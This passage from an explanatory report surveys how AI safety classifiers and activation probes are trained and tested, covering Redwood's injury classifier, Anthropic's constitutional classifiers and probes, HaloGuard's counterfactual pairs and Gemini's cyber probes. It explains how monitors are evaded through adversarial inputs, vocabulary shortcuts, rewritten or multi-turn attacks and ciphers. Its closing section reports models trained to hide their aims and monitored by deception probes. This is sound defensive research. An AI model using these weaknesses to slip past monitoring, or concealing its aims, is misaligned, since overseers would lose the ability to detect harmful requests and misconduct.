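However, access for individuals in cybersecurity has improved. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals, while only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By October Anthropic had opened Defense Access, which includes newer Mythos models, to individuals on paid plans. OpenAI still considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which a beginner will find hard to demonstrate.

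A verification programme also gives attackers a reason to fake credentials. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, such as a public registry or the body that issued a certificate, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. The name on the evidence must match the person or organisation applying.

Attackers may find it easier to steal a genuine account than to fake a professional history, so Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login at its two higher levels and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's programme have needed a passkey tied to a physical device since September 2026. Members without one return to ordinary access.

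Neither measure helps when the credentials and account are genuine but the work is harmful. Scientists at a state weapons programme could have real degrees, publications and a laboratory. Anthropic therefore considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. At every level of access, it also bans extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, so a detector still has to check verified users' requests.

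## Which training examples teach a classifier more than the topic?

A detector's training examples determine what it flags, however much context it receives. If the word "petrol" appears only in unsafe examples, a classifier can learn to flag the word itself. Developers have tried to prevent this by collecting texts that the classifier gets wrong and by generating safe examples that resemble unsafe ones. Some also build counterfactual pairs, which are two examples with the same topic and vocabulary but different intents, and therefore different labels.

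### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began an early project of this kind in 2021. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury. The team hoped to make the classifier so reliable that such sentences would almost never get through.

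*Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes an eight-page guide for the people labelling the sentences. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Hurting a vampire counted, but hurting a skeleton did not. A battle scene was safe if nobody got hurt in the new sentence, so recognising a violent subject was not enough.

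Only 2.4 per cent of randomly chosen continuations contained an injury, so labelling random text would have produced few useful examples. The researchers instead wrote rules to find passages where an injury was likely. One rule looked for "sliced" near a weapon word such as "sword", with no food word such as "bread". They replaced the matching sentence with a new one from the language model, and contractors labelled the result.

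The initial training set had 166,210 examples, 10 per cent of which contained injuries. Although the researchers had searched by keyword, many of the safe examples were probably fight scenes in which the new sentence hurt nobody, so flagging every mention of a sword would have been a poor strategy for the classifier.

The researchers then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training the model on them. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier rated less than 5 per cent likely to contain one. Another language model paraphrased these passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that showed how individual words affected the score. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, and the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary ones each time.

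The final classifier was harder to fool than the original. The average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But on about 100,000 random continuations, both classifiers missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, so adversarial training made no measurable difference to performance on ordinary text.

Both achieved this low miss rate with a threshold below 0.2 per cent, but at that threshold they also rejected about a quarter of the safe sentences. These false positives did very little harm in this task because the language model could write another sentence, and readers judged the filtered stories to be about as good as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot can't generate a replacement in the same way when its filter blocks a user's legitimate question.

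### Where to look for useful examples

People can label only a small share of the available texts, so developers have to choose which ones. Redwood argued in 2021 for choosing texts that the classifier rates as barely safe enough to accept. Suppose it accepts a text only if it rates the chance of safety at 99 per cent or more. If its ratings are accurate, labelling 1,000 texts rated 99.1 per cent safe would reveal about nine that it wrongly accepted, compared with about one in 1,000 texts rated 99.9 per cent safe.

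A critic replied that Redwood should label texts rated about 50 per cent safe, because those labels contain the most information. Each text either describes an injury or doesn't, so a rating of 50 per cent reflects the classifier's ignorance. Information theory measures how much a label is expected to reveal, in bits, as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the chance that the text is unsafe. When p is 0.5, the label provides 1 bit. When p is 0.009, as it is for texts rated 99.1 per cent safe, the label provides about 0.07 bits.

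Another participant objected that information matters only as far as it helps prevent errors. If an unsafe text's safety rating falls from 50 per cent to 0, the system would have rejected it anyway. If the rating falls from 99.1 to 98.9 per cent, it drops below the threshold and the system avoids a mistake. The critic replied that training on doubtful texts could make the classifier better at judging injuries in general, and so improve its ratings near the threshold too.

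Who is right depends on how much learning from doubtful texts helps a classifier judge texts near the threshold, and Redwood published no comparison that would settle this. Its closest evidence comes from experiments with the training error. The logarithmic error used in the earlier petrol example falls by 0.69 when an unsafe text's score rises from 1 to 2 per cent, and by the same amount when it rises from 50 to 100 per cent. With a threshold of 2 per cent, only the smaller rise changes the decision. In experiments they describe as informal, Ziegler and colleagues tried error measures designed to reflect this, but the resulting classifiers behaved very similarly.

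The calculation in favour of labelling near the threshold also assumes accurate ratings, and Redwood described an early version's ratings as extremely inaccurate. Both strategies can also miss unsafe texts if the classifier relies on alarming words. The classifier may be confident that an unsafe text without such words is safe, so the text's score would not be near 50 per cent or the threshold. Adversarial searches can find these texts because people start from an injury and look for a way to describe it that the classifier misses.

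Redwood later said that its first report on the results of its search for failures had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. In a follow-up test, one of its researchers took about 40 minutes to write a blatantly violent passage that the classifier gave a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury. The classifier also rated more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as probably safe, although most such examples contained injuries. Redwood concluded that its model had been too small to learn much from the examples.

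The instructions to contractors were also partly to blame. Redwood asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which was easiest to do by making the injury faint or ambiguous. In one of their examples, the only injury was the implied earlier death of a character's father. Training on cases like this did little to prevent blatant failures. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so they could keep using the same tactics.

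The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise adversarial examples by signs in the writing. About 62 per cent of the tool-assisted training examples contained injuries, compared with 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, so odd wording helped predict the label. Examples collected to make the classifier more robust may therefore have taught it a new shortcut, which was to rely on that wording. This would explain why contractors needed more time to find failures while the error rate on ordinary text stayed the same.

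### Why safe examples help catch unsafe ones

Developers can also write down where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, then generate examples on both sides of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for its original pair of prompt and answer classifiers. The written document, called a constitution, lists harmful subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry.

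Anthropic trained a language model to be helpful but not to refuse, then used it to write prompts on all these subjects and both harmful and harmless answers to each prompt. Another model removed accidental refusals. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples to produce more. If the policy changes, developers can edit the constitution and generate new data, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's biology classifier.

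The team tested whether the list of harmless subjects mattered by training classifiers for chemical weapons without the examples generated from it. They kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless prompts and answers in the training data. Including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40 per cent, where robustness means how well the classifiers catch attempts to get dangerous information.

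Safe examples can have this effect because the team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while flagging at most 5 per cent of a sample of ordinary single prompts. It also set limits for longer conversations and for the over-refusal test OR-Bench. If a classifier gives harmless chemistry questions high scores, its operator has to raise the threshold to stay within such limits, which lets more harmful requests through.

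Suppose a classifier scores ten harmful requests at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 0.95, and scores harmless chemistry questions as high as 0.80. A threshold of 0.82 flags none of the harmless questions but catches only three of the harmful requests. After the classifier is trained on harmless chemistry, the harmless questions score at most 0.40. The operator can then lower the threshold to 0.45 and catch all ten harmful requests, even though their scores haven't changed.

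Part of the improvement could come from the quantity of training data rather than from what the generated examples contain. The classifiers trained without those examples presumably had less data overall, and the team found elsewhere that more data improved robustness. An ablation that replaced the missing examples with an equal number from the ordinary pool would separate the two effects.

A second ablation tested which kinds of safe example were useful. For a classifier that looks only for chemical weapons, a request about robbing a bank counts as safe, because other safeguards are supposed to handle it. The team removed one group of safe examples at a time: harmful requests outside chemistry, harmless chemistry, or harmless requests outside chemistry. Performance fell each time, especially for the classifier that checked answers, and no group was the most important for both classifiers.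 This makes sense because each group rules out a different shortcut. Without requests like the bank robbery, for example, the classifier could treat any criminal request as chemical weapons content.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a similar mixture in training data for a guard that protects AI agents. For each type of risk, the developers include ordinary harmless text, examples of other risks, and safe examples that share surface features with the unsafe ones.

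Examples close to the boundary help only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues left out data from an automated attack generator because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. They got their best results by starting from a model that had only been pretrained, with no safety training. They suggest that safety training teaches a model to classify harm in ways that can conflict with the constitution, for example by treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous.

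An early prototype of these classifiers refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. The later chemical weapons version raised the refusal rate there by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic had greatly expanded the harmless side of the constitution, but it had also changed the thresholds, the model and the amount of data, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to any single change. The new version still wrongly flagged 26 per cent of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5 per cent of questions from an easier chemistry exam. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions, so the remaining errors may reflect limited knowledge of chemistry as well as gaps in the training examples.

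### Building a safe neighbour for every harm

*HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, extends the constitution method from weapons to general safety. Its constitution has 29 policies that describe harms such as terrorism and fraud, and 17 that describe ordinary subjects such as programming and cooking. The 46 policies divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, compared with roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open guard models.

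The guard uses only 75 labels, and the finer divisions are used to generate training data. "Violence" is too broad to have an obvious harmless counterpart, but a subcategory about using flammable substances for arson has several, including forensic science and the analysis of fire investigation reports. The constitution lists the harmless topics likely to be confused with each harmful subcategory, along with words that harmful and harmless uses share, such as "accelerant" and "flammable liquid".

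A language model uses these lists to write counterfactual pairs. The two halves of each pair share a topic and as much vocabulary as possible, but the safe half has a legitimate purpose. It takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensic work, and must not include a request for operational content. To make the safe halves realistic, the developers based them on real laws, court cases, organisations and events. They found and corrected errors in about 3 per cent of these citations.

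The model also imitates the length and tone of real prompts when it writes a pair. The aim is to keep a classifier from learning shortcuts like the one in WildGuard's data, where safe prompts tended to be questions and harmful prompts tended to be commands.

A pair of short prompts shows how this affects training.

| Prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Help me burn down a rival's shop with petrol | Unsafe |
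| Help me show the jury that he wanted to burn down a rival's shop with petrol | Safe |

The word-based classifier described earlier starts by scoring both prompts 0.5. For "petrol", the label minus the score adds up to (1 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.5) = 0 across the two prompts, so its weight does not change. The same is true of "burn", "rival's" and every other word in the unsafe prompt, because the safe prompt contains them all.

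"Jury" appears only in the safe prompt, so its sum is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of safety. The pair therefore removes one shortcut but creates another. An unsafe request to intimidate a jury would help cancel this effect, and other words need similar counterexamples. Developers need many pairs that differ in many ways before intent becomes the most reliable clue.

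### What else is in the training set

HaloGuard's developers combined the pairs with other examples, for a total of 1,259,451.

| Type of example | Number | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | Shows what to block |
| Safe but near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | Prevents false positives on sensitive topics |
| Ordinary safe | 216,137 | 17.2% | Prevents false positives on everyday requests |

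The two groups of safe examples correspond to two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a legitimate request that shares its subject or vocabulary with a harmful one, such as a fire investigator's question about petrol traces. A baseline false positive is an everyday request that isn't close to any particular harm, such as one a guard flags because of its aggressive tone or unusual formatting.

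Recipes contain nothing about arson, so adding them to the training data would do little to help the fire investigator. More forensic questions would likewise be of little help to someone who writes an angry complaint about a late parcel. The developers also made many of the ordinary examples resemble alarming prompts in wording or framing, because very easy examples would teach the guard little.

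Nearly two-thirds of the examples are safe, a far lower share than in ordinary chatbot traffic. The mixture trains the guard to tell safe examples from harmful ones and does not reflect how often harmful requests occur, so the developers used held-out data to set the thresholds separately for each label.

### Keeping related examples together

Developers normally hold out a test set to check the classifier on examples it has not seen. Splitting counterfactual pairs at random undermines this check, because many test examples will closely resemble training examples. About 97 per cent of HaloGuard's examples are in the training set, so if the developers had assigned each example at random, about 97 per cent of the paired test examples would have had their counterparts in the training set.

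A classifier could then use what it had memorised about each pair. If it had seen the arsonist's request during training, it might wrongly mark the prosecutor's request as unsafe because the two look alike, and correctly mark a French translation of the arsonist's request as unsafe for the same reason. Neither verdict shows how well the classifier recognises intent in a new case.

HaloGuard's developers put each prompt, its counterfactual and all their translations and variants together in either the training set or the test set, so that related examples would not appear in both. At Redwood, a bug put 15 examples based on the validation set into the training set, but the researchers found that this had no effect on their results.

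### When only the harmful half gets translated

For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated harmful examples into other languages, but not safe ones. The guard so learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The script had become a shortcut, like the word "petrol" in the earlier example, so the developers translated both halves of each pair into all their target languages.

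Translation also introduced wrong labels. One model refused to translate a text and wrote its refusal in Swahili. The filter looked for refusals in English, so the refusal entered the data as a harmless example. The developers replaced the filter with one that compares meanings across languages.

They call the repair partial. In their multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 22.5 per cent of safe prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, about the same as the 22.1 per cent for English. But it wrongly flagged 68.5 per cent of safe prompts in Indian and other South Asian languages and 62.7 per cent in Southeast Asian languages. The larger model's rates for those two groups were 60.7 and 52.6 per cent.

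The share of harmful examples cannot by itself explain why the guard does worse in these languages. The developers blame a shortage of data and say that the two groups have the lowest shares of harmful examples, at 28.7 and 30.1 per cent, but their data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean has a share of only 25.4 per cent, and the guard does much better there. Poor translations or the underlying model's weaker grasp of some languages could also contribute, but the developers did not test these explanations separately.

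### HaloGuard's results

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9. The best other guard, a 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard, averages 87.0. The table compares the smaller HaloGuard with the best other guard on each test set, and shows whether the developers based their own examples on prompts from the matching training set.

| Test set | HaloGuard F1 | Best other guard's F1 | Matching training prompts used |
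|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 | No |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | No |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 88.9 | Yes |

HaloGuard's largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, two tests for which it was trained on related prompts. The developers kept the test prompts out of training, but learning a collection's style could still help. Some of the other guards had a similar advantage on certain tests, such as WildGuard on WildGuardTest. On the three test sets with no matching training prompts, HaloGuard leads on one, ties on another and trails slightly on the third.

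The developers also used prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, to build the training data. This guard's XSTest results are therefore not fully independent evidence of whether the pairs reduced false positives.

The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, averages an F1 of about 92. The benefit of the extra size is unclear because the developers report two sets of error rates for this model. One gives a false positive rate of 4.7 per cent and a false negative rate of 7.7 per cent, and the other gives 3.5 and 9.6 per cent. The smaller model's rates are 4.3 and 9.5 per cent. The extra size mainly helps the guard catch harmful prompts if the first set is correct, but mainly reduces false alarms if the second is.

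HaloGuard's developers reviewed its apparent errors and attributed most of the misses, but only 3 per cent of the false positives, to wrong labels. Almost all the harmless prompts that HaloGuard flagged were therefore real mistakes. The training data may have reduced over-blocking, but did not eliminate it.

### Do counterfactual pairs deserve the credit?

HaloGuard's experiments do not isolate the effect of the pairs, because the developers did not train the same model on the same amount of data with unpaired safe examples. The good results could come from the pairs, the detailed constitution, the large share of safe examples, the realistic style, the underlying Qwen3.5 model or some combination of these. Ordinary F1 scores also do not show that the guard has learned to recognise intent, because they do not measure whether it labels both halves of a new pair correctly.

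Research on other tasks gives better evidence about pairs. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tested classifiers that read two sentences and judge how the second relates to the first, such as whether it follows from the first or contradicts it. People revised one sentence in each example so that the correct label changed. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, in per cent, after each kind of training.

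| Training examples | Original test | First sentence revised | Second sentence revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

With the same number of training examples, including revised ones raised a classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the first sentence had changed, but lowered it by about four points on the original test. Compared with that classifier, one trained on 60 times as many examples, all of them original, did better on the other two tests but was still 10 points worse when the first sentence had changed.

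The same work shows that training on revised examples can remove a shortcut. A classifier that saw only the second sentence reached 69 per cent accuracy on the original task, even though the correct label depends on both sentences. After training on the original and revised examples together, its accuracy fell to 44 per cent. This fall is a good sign, because it shows that the second sentence alone no longer revealed the label.

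Some evidence suggests that the method carries over to safety. *SafetyPairs* (2025) presents more than 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in features relevant to a safety policy. These images were harder for existing guard models to classify than those in an earlier test set. Training on such pairs helped small guard models learn more from a limited number of examples.

Training on pairs can also make a classifier worse. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) reports that classifiers for sexism and hate speech had higher false positive rates after training on counterfactual examples. The rates tended to be highest when the edits directly targeted the features that define sexism or hate speech. The researchers suggest that this training made the classifiers focus on those features and neglect their context.

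*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains mathematically how pairs can fail. Ideally, an edit changes the features that determine the label and leaves the misleading ones alone. But several features may determine the label, and people who revise examples in simple, repetitive ways may change only a few of them. A classifier can then learn to rely on those few and neglect the rest. For example, if the safe example in every pair mentioned a court, a guard trained on those pairs could learn to detect mentions of courts instead of intent. HaloGuard's nine angles should reduce this risk, though a classifier could still learn nine recurring patterns as shortcuts.

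The choice of safe example matters in pairs of answers too. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which the request stays the same, the unsafe answer provides illegal instructions and the safe answer is a refusal. A classifier trained on such pairs can't rely on the request alone, but it could still learn that refusal phrases mean safety, a shortcut that Feng and colleagues found in guard models. Using safe answers that discuss the subject without operational content would prevent this, provided some unsafe answers also contain refusal phrases.

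HaloGuard's developers could isolate the effect of its pairs by replacing each safe half with an unpaired safe prompt on the same subject, keeping the model and the number of examples in each group constant. If the guard then made more mistakes on new pairs, close matching would explain at least part of its original performance. If it performed equally well, developers could skip the matching and collect more safe examples on dangerous subjects instead.

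## Do a model's internal activations show more than the text does?

The guard models described so far use only the text. A developer can also examine the main model's internal computations as it processes the text. At each layer, or processing step, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. These depend on the surrounding words, so "petrol" produces different activations in an arsonist's request and in a prosecutor's. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, and developers hope it can use what the main model has computed about the text's meaning.

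A probe cannot extract more information about the user than the prompt contains, because the model computes the activations from the prompt. But a probe could still make better use of the text than a word filter does, or show something about the model itself.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe has one weight for each activation and a constant b, called the bias. For each token, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. This sum is written w·h, where w is the list of weights and h the list of the token's activations. The probe averages w·h over all the tokens, adds b and turns the total t into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t).

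Suppose a model has two activations per token, and a three-token prompt produces (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). With weights of 2 and −1, the values of w·h are 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. Adding a bias of −2 gives 1, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of harm of 0.73.

The developer runs labelled prompts through the model, records the activations, and trains w and b on them in the same way as the petrol classifier described earlier. The model itself does not change.

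Probes add little computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, a probe uses 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers, with one multiplication and one addition for each activation. That makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

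### Anthropic's two-stage screening

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6 per cent as much computing power as the main model.

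Averaging the token scores fails on long prompts because a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. If harmless tokens score 0.1 and dangerous ones 0.9, then 20 dangerous tokens in a prompt of 10,000 raise the average only to about 0.102. The researchers therefore also tried a running average, in which the newest token counts for half, and used its highest value. In this example, the running average reaches 0.8 after three dangerous tokens in a row.

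With this change, the probe performed better than a separate classifier that used 2 per cent as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9 per cent. The test included real attacks, but the attackers had been trying to beat other detectors, so the test could not show how well a probe resists people who target it directly.

Anthropic's January 2026 system uses a probe to screen every exchange while the model is writing. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the text, and the system combines the two scores.

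Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score the answer as it appears. A harmful exchange may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag the opening too. The team averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens and weighted the error on each window in proportion to e^z, where z is the window's average score before conversion to a probability. A window with a score of −3 has a relative weight of 0.05, and one with a score of 3 has a weight of about 20. Training therefore barely penalises a low score on a harmless opening but heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

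| System | Relative computing power | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the next stage, so the system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier alone. The system's refusal rate was 0.05 per cent, well below the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system but slightly above the exchange classifier's rate.

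Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That is the lowest rate of the four systems, but a system as vulnerable as the exchange classifier would do this well nearly half the time. The evidence that the new system needs less computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protects better.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the text classifiers tended to make different mistakes. The probe and a text classifier together stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did. Activations may therefore contain useful signals that a separate classifier misses, although this probe had the advantage of drawing on a larger model. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which suggests that it was partly reacting to the subject of a request.

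### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind wanted the probes to work on very long inputs without being trained on them, because including such inputs would have made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers tested this by placing requests among large amounts of code. The harmless test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

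| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 6.1% | 0.7% |

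The selected probe also learns how much weight to give each token, but within short windows, so harmless code elsewhere cannot dilute the signal. Taking the highest value anywhere in the input risks false alarms, because a longer input gives harmless passages more chances to score highly. The running-average probe had this problem.

The selected probe did reasonably well within cybersecurity. It caught 91 per cent of short attack requests and flagged 6.7 per cent of short harmless questions that resembled them, such as questions about how a past data breach happened. Its training data included harmless questions of this kind. It did worse on two other kinds of attack, missing 26 per cent of those that developed over several turns and 42 per cent of those that another model had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 and 21 per cent of these, respectively.

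Google also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and passes the other requests to Flash. Sending about 8 per cent of requests to Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

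### Do probes detect intent or vocabulary?

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether probes for malicious intent depend on particular words. When the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the probes' scores still separated malicious from harmless prompts well after the editing.

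Deleting words from prompts can make a probe rank a harmless prompt above a malicious one. Suppose a probe adds 4 to a prompt's score for "exploit" and 1 for "password". A malicious prompt containing "exploit" scores 4, and a harmless prompt containing "password" scores 1. If researchers delete "exploit" because it predicts the label best, the malicious prompt drops to 0 and ranks below the harmless one.

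One weakness of the test is that removing words can also remove the harm. A request for bomb-making instructions is no longer clearly dangerous without the word "bomb", so even a perfect detector of intent would do worse, but its AUROC should fall towards 0.5, not far below it. The reversal is good evidence that the probes relied on the missing words, though part of it could come from edits that changed malicious prompts more than harmless ones. A stricter test would edit both kinds equally and have people relabel the edited prompts.

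In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced words instead of deleting them. They had a language model turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that were more than 98 per cent accurate on the original prompts wrongly flagged between 63 and 92 per cent of the harmless versions. When the researchers rephrased some of these harmless versions, the probes correctly classified between 83 and 100 per cent of the rephrased prompts as harmless.

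These probes kept flagging prompts after the alarming words were removed, so they were reacting largely to the form of the sentence. They also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest. The shortcut a probe learns probably depends on its training data. In the same study, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent on familiar data, so a high score on such data is weak evidence that a probe has learned anything deeper.

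The probes did even worse on new collections. One based on Google's Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, but about 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in another collection. When Wang and colleagues instead asked smaller language models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. The models could recognise harm, but training on these examples had not produced probes that used that ability.

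### Harmless topics as a control

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows that a probe's perfect score can mean little. Frank trained probes to separate 24 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, from 24 matched questions about other subjects. The probes were 100 per cent accurate on their training examples in all nine models tested.

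Frank then trained probes on pairs of harmless topics, with eight prompts on each. In the model with the full set of controls, the probes separated food from technology, science from history, and geography from music equally well. When Frank shuffled the labels of the 48 political and matched questions, the probes still fitted them perfectly at nearly every layer. With only 48 examples and 4,096 activations for each, a linear classifier can fit any division of the examples.

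Testing on new topics was more informative. Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth, repeating this for each topic. Average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 94 to 100 per cent across eight models. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50 per cent. The probes had therefore learned something general about political sensitivity, which is a property of the topic rather than of what the user wants.

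This control does not discredit the results from Anthropic and Google, which come from new examples and much larger training sets. But new examples can share an accidental clue with the training data. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. A probe separated clean inputs from attacked ones almost perfectly, but this did not establish that it had detected malicious content.

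### Can better training help?

Training probes on harmless examples from sensitive topics does not fully prevent false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes still raised false alarms over technical terms in harmless biology, even though the training data included many harmless scientific exchanges. They attribute this partly to training methods that let a few high-scoring passages determine the classification.

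Their own probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one alarming term is not enough to flag an exchange. Training also penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges. With thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of harmless exchanges, the probe caught about 36 per cent more harmful ones than earlier probes of this type.

The subject still mattered a great deal. He et al. measured performance at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent, on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing scores about 2. On one model, their probe scored 96 when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 68 when they were biology conversations. A probe based on Google's design fell from 93 to 20. The harmful examples also differed between the two tests, so the subject may not explain the whole decline.

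*The Illusion of Intent* proposes contrastive training on counterfactual pairs. A common way to do this is to reward the probe for the gap between the scores of the two prompts instead of judging each prompt separately. For a linear probe, the gap is

w·(h₁ − h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the average activations for the malicious and harmless prompts. Anything that contributes equally to both prompts cancels out. If "petrol" adds 3 to both scores and the wish to commit arson adds 1 to one of them, the gap is 1. Training then has no reason to increase the weight on "petrol", but it can widen the gap by giving more weight to signs of intent.

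In a small pilot, this training made probes much more reliable on pairs with the same vocabulary. A pilot cannot show whether the method works in ordinary traffic, and the pairs can introduce new shortcuts, such as the word "jury" in the earlier example.

Research on lie detection offers some further support. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines probes that may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than the lie. A probe trained on examples that broke the link between being told to lie and lying reached an AUROC of 0.976 in a test where the instructions gave no clue about whether the answer was true. An earlier probe, on a different model, scored only 0.171 in this test, although it had done almost perfectly on three other checks for misleading clues.

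### What activations can reveal about the model

Activations can help when the text is hard for a separate detector to read. He et al. tested a probe on exchanges written in five ciphers. Its AUROC was about 0.60 when the underlying model could not read the ciphers, and rose to as much as 0.99 after the model had learned to decode them, though the probe itself had not changed.

A probe can also predict how the model will respond. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of a prompt to predict whether the answer would be unsafe. On Llama 3.1, the AUROC was 0.983. It was still 0.973 on harmful requests alone, where recognising that a request is harmful does not help. On three other models, the overall AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.938. Language models labelled the answers, so the probes may have learned some of those models' errors.

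In one example, a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests gave the prompt a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe answers gave it 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful but the model didn't comply. A company could use the second kind of probe to find the harmful requests that its model is about to answer. Karne found that guards were most likely to miss these requests.

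Li and colleagues also found that their probes for harmful requests worked fairly well on data from an outside source, with AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Probes can therefore learn more than vocabulary, although Wang and colleagues' probes generalised very badly.

A model's own misconduct is harder to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behaved almost identically. The first had learned to hide its aims, and the second had learned to treat its harmful behaviour as right. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the first model 96 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent, which was less often than it flagged an ordinary, honest model (33 per cent).

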